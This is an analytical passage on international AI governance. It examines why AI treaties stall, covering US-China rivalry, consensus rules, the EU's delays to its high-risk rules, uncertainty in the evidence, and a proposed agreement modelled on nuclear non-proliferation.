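Rivalry between the United States and China may partly explain why few texts on AI have become law, since a government that fears falling behind will not want to accept limits that its rival might secretly break. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority, and that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. But rivalry does not rule out agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms treaties during the Cold War. It also does not explain why the Council of Europe's convention, which China has not joined, has only one ratification.

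Some of the weakness comes from the need for consensus. In the G20, the United States or China can block an agreement by withholding support. Negotiators can win over reluctant governments with exemptions, but the treaty may then cover little of the danger. They can also go ahead without those governments. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* compares a future UN agreement on AI with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers have not joined. An AI treaty that the main developers' governments did not join would likewise not bind them. But the need for consensus does not explain the delay to the Council of Europe convention, because five governments could bring it into force without waiting for the others.

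Fear of slowing growth has delayed some of the EU's rules on AI. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. These rules affect many ordinary businesses. The EU did not postpone enforcement of its rules on very large harms, perhaps because only the few companies that develop the most capable models have to follow them.

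Disagreement over the evidence also makes a treaty harder to negotiate. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that it was "highly uncertain" whether AI's capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. These doubts are a reason to hesitate over a worldwide ban, but a weaker objection to compulsory testing and incident reporting, which would help to resolve the doubts. The EU and California already require both in some form.

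Rivalry is probably the largest obstacle to an agreement that includes the United States and China, but the convention's slow progress among allies seems due more to low priority and reluctance to accept outside monitoring.

Supporters of flexible texts argue that a treaty would be out of date before it took effect. The OECD had to revise its definition of AI after four years, and EU negotiators changed their computing threshold by a factor of ten within months. A treaty with a fixed threshold could miss a dangerous model that developers trained more efficiently. Voluntary texts are also quicker to agree on, and the Bletchley wording appeared in a binding law in well under a year.

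A binding rule can still be adaptable. The AI Act gives developers a lasting duty to assess and reduce risks, while the Commission can update the computing threshold and experts can revise the code of practice. The long delay in raising the Paris Convention's liability amounts shows the danger of writing numbers into a treaty. An AI treaty could put such details in an annex that members can change by vote.

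In November 2026 the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution that, among other things, seeks an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that members want the EU to take a leading role. The resolution does not oblige any government to open negotiations. Nuclear inspectors measure uranium and plutonium. Inspectors under an AI agreement could check large data centres and their chips, but would still lack an agreed test for whether a model was dangerous.
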